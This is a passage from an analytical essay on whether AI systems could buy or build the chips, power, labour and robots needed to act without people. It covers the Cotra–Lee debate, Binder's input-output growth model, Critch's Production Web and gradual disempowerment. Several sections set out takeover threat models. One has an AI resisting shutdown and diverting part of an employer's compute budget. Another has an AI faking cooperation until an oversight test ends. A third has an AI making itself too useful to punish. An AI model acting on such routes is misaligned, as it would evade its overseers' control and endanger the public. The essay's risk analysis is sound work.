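Scarcity is a weaker obstacle to a single buyer than to the whole industry. Cloud companies will receive about 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, by the Taiwanese estimate above. The 400,000 chips at Abilene would be about 1.5% of that, though the chips aren't all alike. A buyer that needs one campus has to be near the front of the queue, but a buildout large enough to change the balance of power between AI and people might need a large share of world output. The buyer would then have to take supplies from the richest companies in the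 world, which would notice. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's most advanced capacity.

### Renting instead of building

An organisation can get computing power without building anything, and most AI companies get at least some of theirs this way. At Abilene, Crusoe and its investors provide the buildings, Oracle leases them and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Each company in this chain does less physical work and more contracting than the one before it.

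| Approach | What the buyer arranges | What it waits for | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre | Land, permits, power, contractors, equipment, chips | Everything in the first table | Utility, government, fuel supplier |
| Lease a building and buy the chips | A lease and the computing hardware | An available building, then the chips | The same, plus the landlord |
| Rent running computers | A service contract and payment | A provider with spare machines | The same, plus the provider, within minutes |

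Renting raises the share of buying and coordination to nearly 100% of the customer's own work. It also makes small amounts of computing power affordable. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour. Then 10,000 chips for a 30-day month cost:

10,000 × 720 hours × $3 = $21.6 million

Those chips would equal 2.5% of the Abilene campus, so building the same capacity would cost about $1 billion and take years. An AI agent with access to a company's cloud account could rent machines with no knowledge of transformers, provided that its spending limit allowed it. (For foreign customers, US export controls now also reach some remote use.)

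Larger leases take longer, and most of the difficulty lies outside the paperwork. OpenAI and Oracle discussed an expansion at Abilene with Crusoe from mid-2025 until they gave up in early 2026. According to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*, financing and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts prolonged the talks. Full power was also about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a better chip. A faster negotiator could have reached the same decision sooner but would not have removed these obstacles.

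Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the site and keep it from going to a tenant that used a rival's chips. Microsoft took over the expansion in March 2026. Its campus will have 900 megawatts of capacity, and Crusoe expects the first building to have power in mid-2027. By contracting with Crusoe, Microsoft avoided much of the work of finding land and assembling a construction team, though Crusoe still had to build the campus.

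Renting moves the physical work to someone else, and existing capacity is limited. If providers have no spare chips, a new customer has to outbid another or wait for someone to build more. An AI trying to add to the world's computing power would still depend on every step in the first table, whoever carried it out.

Renting also gives the customer much less control. The owner of a rented machine can read its records, change its software and switch it off. A company can usually accept this because it has a contract and can sue. Rented machines are the easiest for an AI to get, but an AI acting against its provider's wishes could not rely on a court, so people could take these machines back more easily than any others it obtained.

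## Hired hands, robots and know-how: the work left after the buying

A company that rents 10,000 chips gets the use of a data centre without employing an electrician. Part of the rent pays the electricians who keep the building running, and some of the rest eventually reaches the people who wound the transformers and mined the copper. For almost everything in a physical buildout, the buyer pays for the results of human labour without needing to know how to do the work.

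An AI can rely on hired workers only as long as they are willing to work for the money. An AI that can order a transformer may have no way of making one, so its supply would end if the factory's workers died, went on strike or refused to deal with it. AI-run shops also rely on human staff, and at least 80% of the hours on a data-centre site go to work other than buying and coordinating.

### Milestones on the way to doing without people

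Ajeya Cotra set out a test for self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. AI systems pass if they could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep their existing hardware running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra writes that today's AI clearly can't do this.

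Skill alone would not be enough for AI systems to keep running without people. If AI could operate repair robots at a power station but people still did the repairs, the station might fail soon after the people died. Cotra expects the AI industry to close any such gap between what AI can do and what it is used for within a couple of years, because chipmakers and AI companies would save time and money by automating their own work.

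AI would reach some weaker milestones sooner. One way to define them is by how many people an AI population would still need and whether those people need expertise. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, Cotra describes a thousand unskilled labourers who wear head cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Once a few thousand or a few hundred were enough, an AI could rely on a small group that it had coerced or won over.

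Another post in Planned Obsolescence defines milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it:

| Milestone | Output without people |
|---|---|
| None yet | Falls to zero |
| Adequacy | Falls steeply, but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Falls less than it would without the AI systems |
| Supremacy | Rises, because people were only getting in the way |

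Cotra says no major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors greatly increase a farmer's output, but a farm with tractors and no people produces nothing. She thinks AI research may be close. She expects AI production, her term for the whole chain of chip factories, toolmakers and power plants behind AI, to take longer, because AI must first spread to enough workplaces and have enough machines to operate.

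### People working under an AI's instructions

An AI without good robots could direct human workers instead. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe this as the first stage of an "industrial explosion", in which growth in physical production drives further growth. In the second stage, robots replace human labourers and build more robots. In the third, microscopic machines do the building. The first stage could come soonest because it requires AI that is good at giving instructions but doesn't require better robots.

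Workers would carry phones or other sensors that let an AI see and hear what they were doing. The AI could tell a trainee electrician which cable to connect next, or point out a mistake before anyone switched on the power. It could compare many workers to find faster methods for a whole factory. It could also do the operations manager's job in much finer detail, following everyone on a large project and changing the plan as soon as one crew fell behind.

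Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 times | Workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers lose their jobs to AI and switch to physical work |

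The product is 12, which they round to 10. They think the change could come quickly, perhaps within a few years, depending on regulation and how well people adapt. They call the work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its conclusions.

Their own evidence allows a range from about 2.7 to 14. The low end is 1.6 × 1.7, which assumes nobody changes jobs, and the high end is 1.9 × 3.7 × 2. The first two factors probably overlap, since some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers.

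Some advantages of the best workers and firms would also be hard to pass on through an earpiece. About one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, and that worker may be unusually strong or have 20 years of practice. Productive firms often have better machines. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three.

The estimate's biggest weakness may be that it counts workers but leaves out the equipment and materials they need. Ten times the output would take far more steel, machines and electricity. A builder waiting two and a half years for a transformer could not have got one by giving workers better instructions. The transformer factory could use AI-directed labour too, but it would soon need more winding machines and more of the special steel for the cores. A large gain therefore seems more likely in work that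 lacks skilled people, such as wiring a building, than in work that lacks equipment.

People may also dislike the job. Lee says he hopes that nobody would put up with having an AI direct every movement. Many would probably accept it for good enough pay, though, and an AI with a large budget could offer that. AI-directed labour is then an extension of procurement, since the AI supplies the plan and some of the expertise and hires people by the hour for the rest. It still depends on those people, who can quit.

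### The debate over robots

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from Lee's experience writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small delivery robots were bringing students lunch. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repair costs and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after the first fully capable prototype to put 100 million to a billion humanoid robots to work.

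Lee's doubts about today's robots start with their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, while a robot that dances well may struggle with a drinks can. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*, from Lee's own newsletter Understanding AI, includes an example that supports Cotra's view. In 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots could serve drinks when people controlled them remotely, so their software, rather than their hands, kept them from bartending on their own.

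Robot hardware has kept improving. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, from December 2026, reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity but still lack human sensitivity, which lets a person find a single grain of sand by touch. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. Yet more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection.

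Repairs could be a bigger problem than robots' hands. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. If each robot broke down weekly and took a person four hours to fix, one full-time repairer could look after ten robots, and a million robots would need 100,000 repairers. Better robots might repair one another, but they would need the dexterity that Lee thinks is missing.

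City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots that do the simple job of loading parts into machines at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese car-parts factory. Over a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. They succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At a 98% success rate, they would have failed to load about 1,200 parts, and somebody presumably had to sort out many of those. The article predicts that humanoids will be unable to do wiring, welding or painting for at least another eight years.

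Lee thinks companies will mostly prefer cheap, specialised robots that do at least 90% of a job alongside a person who brings over the parts or fixes the machine. Some manufacturers want more automation than that. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that Samsung plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents doing the foreman's job. But most humanoids in factories are still being tested.

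Both sides agree that the number of robots is worth watching. UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* reports that makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, and that the market researcher IDC expects more than 750,000 a year by 2030. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2037, slightly after Cotra's ten years and much earlier than Lee forecasts. But Lee doesn't accept that the trend has started, because he thinks robots this limited shouldn't count.

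Cotra thinks very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and use human assistants to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so her forecast does not depend entirely on humanoids. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a route like this but thinks it could take decades. Neither offers much evidence about this path, so the robot forecasts are easier to test.

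### Know-how in chip factories

Another of Lee's reasons for doubt is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that GDPval's tasks mostly left out. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

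A chip buyer pays to use this knowledge without having to learn it, and can also hire the engineers who have it. Replacing those engineers with AI is harder, because their knowledge isn't written down in a manual.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, especially while AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

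Lee is unsure about the profits. He suspects chip factories have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to deal with faults, so replacing those people might not produce many more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a lack of trained staff holds back new factories in the United States. If so, an AI that could do their work would be worth far more than the wages it saved, because companies could build factories where there are no experts.

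ZhaoFeng's robots are a small example of learning by trial and error. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn. Dropping a car part thousands of times costs little, but mistakes in a chip factory can ruin expensive wafers, and the cause may take weeks to show up. The same method would therefore be slower and more expensive there.

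AI-directed labour could speed up the learning. The cameras and microphones that an AI uses to guide workers also record what skilled workers do. Some robotics companies already pay for such recordings. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they do their normal jobs, and sometimes pays their entire salary if the work is interesting enough. Recordings help most with knowledge that shows in people's movements. A video might not show why an engineer distrusts a sensor reading, but an AI could ask the engineer.

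### What every industry buys from every other

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The estimate starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The US government bases these tables on a survey it runs every five years, and the latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017.

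The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

An invented economy with two industries shows how it works. Each dollar of steel takes 50 cents of electricity to make, and each dollar of electricity takes 20 cents of steel, for things like pylons and boiler parts. The table of these purchases is called A:

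| A | Per $1 of steel | Per $1 of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used | $0 | $0.20 |
| Electricity used | $0.50 | $0 |

Customers outside the two industries want $90 million of steel and no electricity. Making that steel takes $45 million of electricity, which takes another $9 million of steel, which takes another $4.5 million of electricity, and so on in ever smaller rounds. The formula adds up all the rounds at once:

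x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here x is the total output of each industry, d is what the customers want, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. For this economy, (I − A)⁻¹ is:

| Total output needed | Per $1 of steel for customers | Per $1 of electricity for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | $1.11 | $0.22 |
| Electricity | $0.56 | $1.11 |

Multiplying the first column by $90 million gives $100 million of steel and $50 million of electricity. The electricity industry uses $10 million of the steel, and customers get the other $90 million.

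Wages do not appear in A. After buying electricity, the steel industry has 50 cents of each dollar left for wages, profits and taxes, or $50 million. The electricity industry has 80 cents, or $40 million. These add up to $90 million, the amount the customers paid. The whole price of the steel goes to workers, owners and governments when it is traced back through every supplier. The buyer has therefore paid for all the labour without arranging any of it.

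### How the model gets a doubling time of about a year

Growth also depends on equipment. Suppose each industry needs $1 of equipment for every $1 it produces in a year, and all of it consists of steel. The two industries then own $150 million of equipment. If they reinvest the $90 million of steel instead of selling it to customers, and nothing wears out:

growth rate = $90 million ÷ $150 million = 0.6 a year

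doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 years

If 10% of the equipment wears out every year, replacing it costs $15 million, which leaves $75 million for growth and lengthens the doubling time to 1.4 years.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does the same with about 400 industries. It adds a table of the equipment and buildings each industry needs and another of how fast those assets wear out. It then calculates the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, because those industries make what other industries need to expand.

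A real economy with only this equipment would stop growing when it ran out of workers. Binder removes that limit by assuming that robots and computers do all the work, including physical labour, so they must be bought too. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, and one server does the mental work of more than a hundred workers.

The next table adds Binder's complications one at a time. The first column of results assumes today's working hours, and the second assumes factories run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance.

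| What the model includes | Doubling time, today's hours | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| + construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + people consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The doubling time of about a year therefore depends on reinvesting nearly everything. Consumption slows growth more than any other complication. The cost of robots has less effect than one might expect. If robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

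Present robots may be much less productive than Binder assumes. He has each robot work around the clock at a human's pace, producing work worth $30 an hour, so that it earns back its $30,000 cost in six weeks. A robot that worked 1,000 hours a year at 40% of a person's speed would earn $12,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself. The robots at ZhaoFeng are roughly like this if each ran for the full 1,000 hours, and they may have run for less. Binder would reply that his model describes a world in which AI can already do any remote job, and that such an AI would control robots much better. That is plausible, but the doubling time then follows from automation and is not evidence that automation will happen. Binder acknowledges that economists who expect slow growth may be right to doubt full automation.

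The one-year figure also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's American economy, which has plenty of shops and houses but few machine-tool factories. Even with every job automated, electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

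These calculations assume good procurement. In the second part, an imaginary planner decides at every moment where to invest for the fastest possible growth. It never orders the wrong component, and no supplier inflates its orders. Automated industry might come closer to this than companies do today, but the erratic orders of the Beer Game agents suggest that it wouldn't happen by itself.

Broad categories could also hide a shortage, because a table in dollars doesn't show when only one company in the world can make a particular machine. One reader of the series suggested that the most advanced chip factories might be the hardest thing to double every year, because they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but had not studied the problem in detail and accepted that a large category might hide such a shortage.

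### If one task in 20 stays human

Binder argues that even if robots could not learn every task and people still had to do one in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because automation would free everyone else to help with the rest.

The arithmetic is right. Take 100 workers who share 20 equally long tasks, five people to a task. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and the 95 people who did them move to the last one. A hundred people can do 20 times as much of it as five could. More generally:

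possible growth = share of workers who can do the remaining task ÷ share who did it before

If 5% of the workforce does a task now and everyone could learn it, output could grow 20-fold (100% ÷ 5%). If only a tenth of the workforce could do it, output could double, and if nobody else could learn it, output could not grow. The claim that moving workers can greatly raise output therefore holds well for carrying boxes and poorly for adjusting chipmaking machines, unless AI can talk workers from other fields through the adjustment. AI-directed labour would help a lot here if it worked as Davidson and Hadshar hope, but Lee's point about tacit knowledge suggests that it would work least well on the most specialised tasks.

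Workers also have to be where the work is. Lee imagines a mine in Chile where machines do 99% of the work, but a spare worker in Ohio can't do the remaining 1%. Keeping one person on site for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time workers at 40 hours each, even if they have little to do. The table shows the effect at sites of different sizes when people still do 5% of the work.

| Workers before automation | Work left for people | Workers needed on site | Growth per worker |
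|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 workers' worth | 50 | 20 times |
| 100 | 5 workers' worth | 5 | 20 times |
| 20 | 1 worker's worth | 4.2 | 4.8 times |
| 5 | 0.25 workers' worth | 4.2 | 1.2 times |

Binder's claim fits large factories and mines but not small or scattered sites. The table is too pessimistic about sites that can wait a day for a travelling technician, such as many pumps and telephone masts. Companies could also move production to fewer, larger sites. But Lee's examples include much work that is hard to gather in one place, such as replacing cables on telephone poles and pulling fibre through crawl spaces.

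AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* offers some support for Binder. It argues that the tasks hardest to automate tend to be rare and outside the normal flow of work, so factories could need far fewer people even without human-level robots. If so, the human share might be well under one in 20. But sites keep somebody on hand in case such rare tasks come up.

Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before a shortage of workers limits growth. Extending the second part's figures at today's hours, without construction delays, gives about nine years for a 20-fold expansion, which is a long time in AI. Lee's counterexample is Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. Waymo now has a working driverless taxi, but the last 1% took much longer than many people had predicted.

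Even if Binder is right about growth, the economy he describes would not be self-sufficient. One-twentieth of the 155.5 million jobs in the American survey is about 7.8 million, and if those people stopped work, everything that depended on them would stop too. By the time output had risen 20-fold, all 155.5 million people would be needed for the remaining task.

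## Whether the ability to buy resources amounts to the ability to take over

An economy that needs people for one task in 20 can't run without them, however good an AI is at buying. Buying could still lead to a loss of human control in two main ways. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its owners don't share, could use purchases to build up power before anyone stops it. Or people could hand so much of production to automated companies that they can no longer steer it, even if no AI system planned this.

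### An AI that buys for itself

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the first route might start. An AI manages a company's supply chain, and backup suppliers and dedicated computing hardware help it keep goods moving. Being shut down during a busy period would hurt its results, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

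A sensible human manager would also ask for a second supplier and some spare computers. An agent trying to get the computers for its own use could give its employer the same reasons for the request, and they would be true.

Even a small diversion could be large in absolute terms. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic recently bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity because customers wanted more than it had booked. Suppose an agent arranged purchases on that scale and misused 1% of the money, at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier:

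$50 million ÷ $3 = 16.7 million chip-hours, or about 7,700 chips running for 90 days

That is a lot of computing power, but the chips would still be in another company's building, and the provider would have records of what ran on them. The agent would have to use those 90 days to gain something more lasting, such as access to other companies' systems or influence over important people, and that would take skills other than purchasing.

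### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story about the second route. Critch calls it the Production Web. The first version begins with management:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
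2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Companies that automate fewer of their decisions fall behind.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster and more creatively. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually the group needs nothing from companies outside it.
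4. One company makes an engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies. The workers get generous retirement packages.
5. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records that an audit would need.
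6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. Competition law is little help, because it looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
7. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
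8. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Purchasing and negotiation matter most in steps 2 and 3. Step 4 requires robots far better than today's. Step 7 mentions strong defences but not who sold them or why governments allowed the sale.

Critch also describes a second and third version of this scenario, and all three end in extinction. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the others either copy them or fall behind.

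Critch argues that competition rewards whichever company automates next, so it matters little whether managers or engineers are replaced first, as long as both eventually are. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and the others keep going if one wanders off.

This claim is reasonable for the end of the scenario, provided that companies do eventually automate every job that matters, but it is less convincing for the middle stages. If software replaced managers but robots never replaced electricians, the scenario would stall at step 4, and the electricians could still switch things off.

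A fourth, much faster version relies most on buying. In it, organisations that consist of software earn digital currency by arranging deals over email. They buy computing resources from human companies, which they use to get better at bargaining. Within six months they have hired mining and construction firms to build defended facilities. They also employ about 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots to build 10,000 free houses a day, partly to win public approval.

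By the second year, these organisations own factories that each build five more factories a day. That is about 2.6 doublings a day, or more than 900 a year. In Binder's model, which already assumes full automation, one doubling takes about a year. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could happen, and this part of the timetable is best ignored.

### Whether automated firms would still serve their owners

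Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the story doesn't explain why the companies stop benefiting their shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm, one whose AI does what its owners want, could also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, then use the proceeds as its owners wished. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other firms' AI worked to secure electricity.

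One possible answer is that firms which spend money on people grow more slowly than firms which reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this handicap is very small. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold:

owner's remaining share = 10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99 − 1) = 69% of the original share

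Christiano roughly estimated a loss of about half, but this simple model gives less than a third. The owner would still be 6,900 times richer while spending five times the share of income that the others spend. The loss would matter more for things that don't grow with the economy, such as land.

Critch answered with a story about a board of directors. At first, the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. In this story, the problem is caused by the boards' failure to bargain, and each AI is following its instructions.

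Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects companies to accept a little less of it each time. They disagree partly about what "alignment" means and partly about how much checking costs in practice.

The GDPval results give Critch some support, since experts took far longer to check GPT-5's work than GPT-5 took to produce it. But owners don't have to review every decision to keep control. Shareholders today never see a purchase order, and rely instead on being able to replace the managers and get their money. A board could test once a year whether it could still stop the company and recover its assets, with almost no loss of speed. The test would have to be hard to fake, because a misaligned AI might cooperate until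 the test was over.

In a later post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch puts more of the blame on people. He expects that 1% to 10% of them will tolerate an economy that replaces humanity with machines, and that they will gain power as that economy grows. This could happen even if their AI systems were perfectly obedient. The argument answers Christiano more directly than the story about the board does, because the firms serve their owners, who don't mind the result.

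Critch gives this gradual process a 50% chance of causing human extinction, in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable AI systems. He places most of that 50% between 2030 and 2040. In the 2021 comments, he put the chance of a similar gradual extinction this century at 10% or more. These figures are his personal judgements. His view of people's attitudes comes partly from talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, who may be quite unlike the people who own steelworks or power companies.

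### How people could lose influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains more generally why an automated economy might stop serving people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, people would earn less from working, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

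Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI choose suppliers and investments because it will eventually decide better and faster, and companies that insist on close human oversight may become uncompetitive. People can lose influence this way without any AI system seeking power, if each company lets AI make one more kind of decision every year.

They separate relative disempowerment, in which people are richer but steer less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows 32-fold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 5%:

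32 × 5% = 1.6 times their original income

People would be 60% richer and would probably feel that things were going well. But they would have little say over the other 95%, and they might be outbid for land or energy. If their share fell to 2%, they would have only 64% of their original income, even though the economy would look enormously successful.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar illusion. AI agents carry out huge numbers of transactions, including logistics, and GDP rises sharply. But some of the output goes to the agents' own expansion, which leaves less for people to consume or invest. If output rose from $100 billion to $150 billion and agents diverted $60 billion of it, a government that looked only at GDP would see a boom, even though people would have only $90 billion left.

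However, the labour figures don't show that AI systems would end up with the money. Under present law, the companies ultimately belong to people, governments or other human institutions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a good income through shares, redistribution or a basic income. They worry that people would have less power to defend this income, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

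A fully automated economy could still make what people want. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy with no people in production or management, which aims to maximise output weighted by the prices people pay. However, market prices give little weight to the wants of people with no money. McAllester also asks whether automated pursuit of that aim could go wrong as the economy changes.

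### Willing sellers and a source of money

A few companies make most advanced chips and large turbines, so a handful of them could stop an AI's buildout by refusing to sell. This would work well against a buyer that everyone knew to be dangerous, but human smugglers have already used false buyers to get large numbers of servers. On the second route, the buyers wouldn't need to lie, because their orders would be legal and profitable. A seller who refused one would lose the business to a competitor.

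For an AI acting alone, money is also a serious obstacle, and misusing an employer's budget still looks like the easiest way around it.

The second route has a better answer, because an automated economy could pay for its own growth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when this happens. Building robots and AI systems takes investment, and part of the money now comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can run short of funds. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which this stops being a problem:

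savings from capital income + savings from AI labour income ≥ investment that further automation needs

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, further automation needs $25 billion, and owners save half their income.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human wages | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| Income from AI labour | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Income from other capital | $35 billion | $35 billion |
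| Owners' savings | $20 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Enough without workers' savings? | No, $5 billion short | Yes |

Total output is the same in both columns. The economy passes the threshold because income has moved from workers to the owners of AI. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can strengthen breakaway even when it slightly lowers output.

But the $27.5 billion belongs to people. An economy that no longer needs workers' savings still needs its owners to keep investing, and they could decide to stop. Breakaway removes one form of workers' influence, but it helps an AI take control only if the owners also lose theirs.

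### Large projects in plain sight

Nobody can hide a building site the size of Abilene, so neighbours, reporters and governments all have a chance to object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of very capable AI could transform society before such AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He concludes that a smooth decline that nobody resists is unlikely, but he doesn't claim that the future will be peaceful.

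Data centres already face some resistance. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) mentions the political effects of fast-rising electricity bills in the communities that host them, and Lordstown has banned future ones. Residents worried about their bills could block a project even if nobody had guessed its real purpose.

However, people can watch a project being built without seeing anything wrong, because a data centre that an AI planned to misuse would look like any other. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance harder to organise.

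In the comments on Critch's post, Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, was more optimistic about governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. These governments would hear about the danger in time if their AI advisers were honest. In Critch's third version, some governments do notice the danger, but they can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Visibility therefore protects people best early on, when a project is still easy to stop.

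### Cutting off supplies

If an AI openly turned against people, they could stop trading with it. How soon that would hurt depends on what they withheld.

| What people withhold | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Grid power and gas | Computers stop as soon as batteries and stored fuel run out |
| Access to rented machines | The provider can end it within minutes |
| Repairs and spare parts | Hardware fails over months and years |
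| New chips | Existing chips keep working, but the AI can't expand |

If an AI held the 400,000 chips at Abilene, had its own power, and lost 10% of the chips each year without replacing them, about 236,000 (59%) would still work after five years. A ban on chip sales alone would give it years to look for another source of chips, so electricity matters much more in the short run.

People also have to be willing to do the cutting off. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models this as a game. A misaligned AI chooses whether to buy what it wants or steal it, and people then choose whether to punish theft, for example by capping its electricity or computing power. The threat works if punishing costs people less than putting up with the theft. With some invented payoffs:

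| | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 10 | 10 |
| AI steals, people do nothing | 15 | −8 |
| AI steals, people punish it cheaply | −20 | −5 |
| AI steals, people punish it at great cost | −20 | −12 |

If people lose 5 by punishing theft, they will punish it, because they lose 8 by putting up with it. The AI expects this and trades. If they lose 12 by punishing theft, they will put up with it, and the AI steals. This gives a precise meaning to step 7 of the Production Web. When hospitals and food suppliers depend on AI-run companies, cutting those companies off harms people more and the threat of punishment stops being believable, so an AI could become safer from punishment by being useful.

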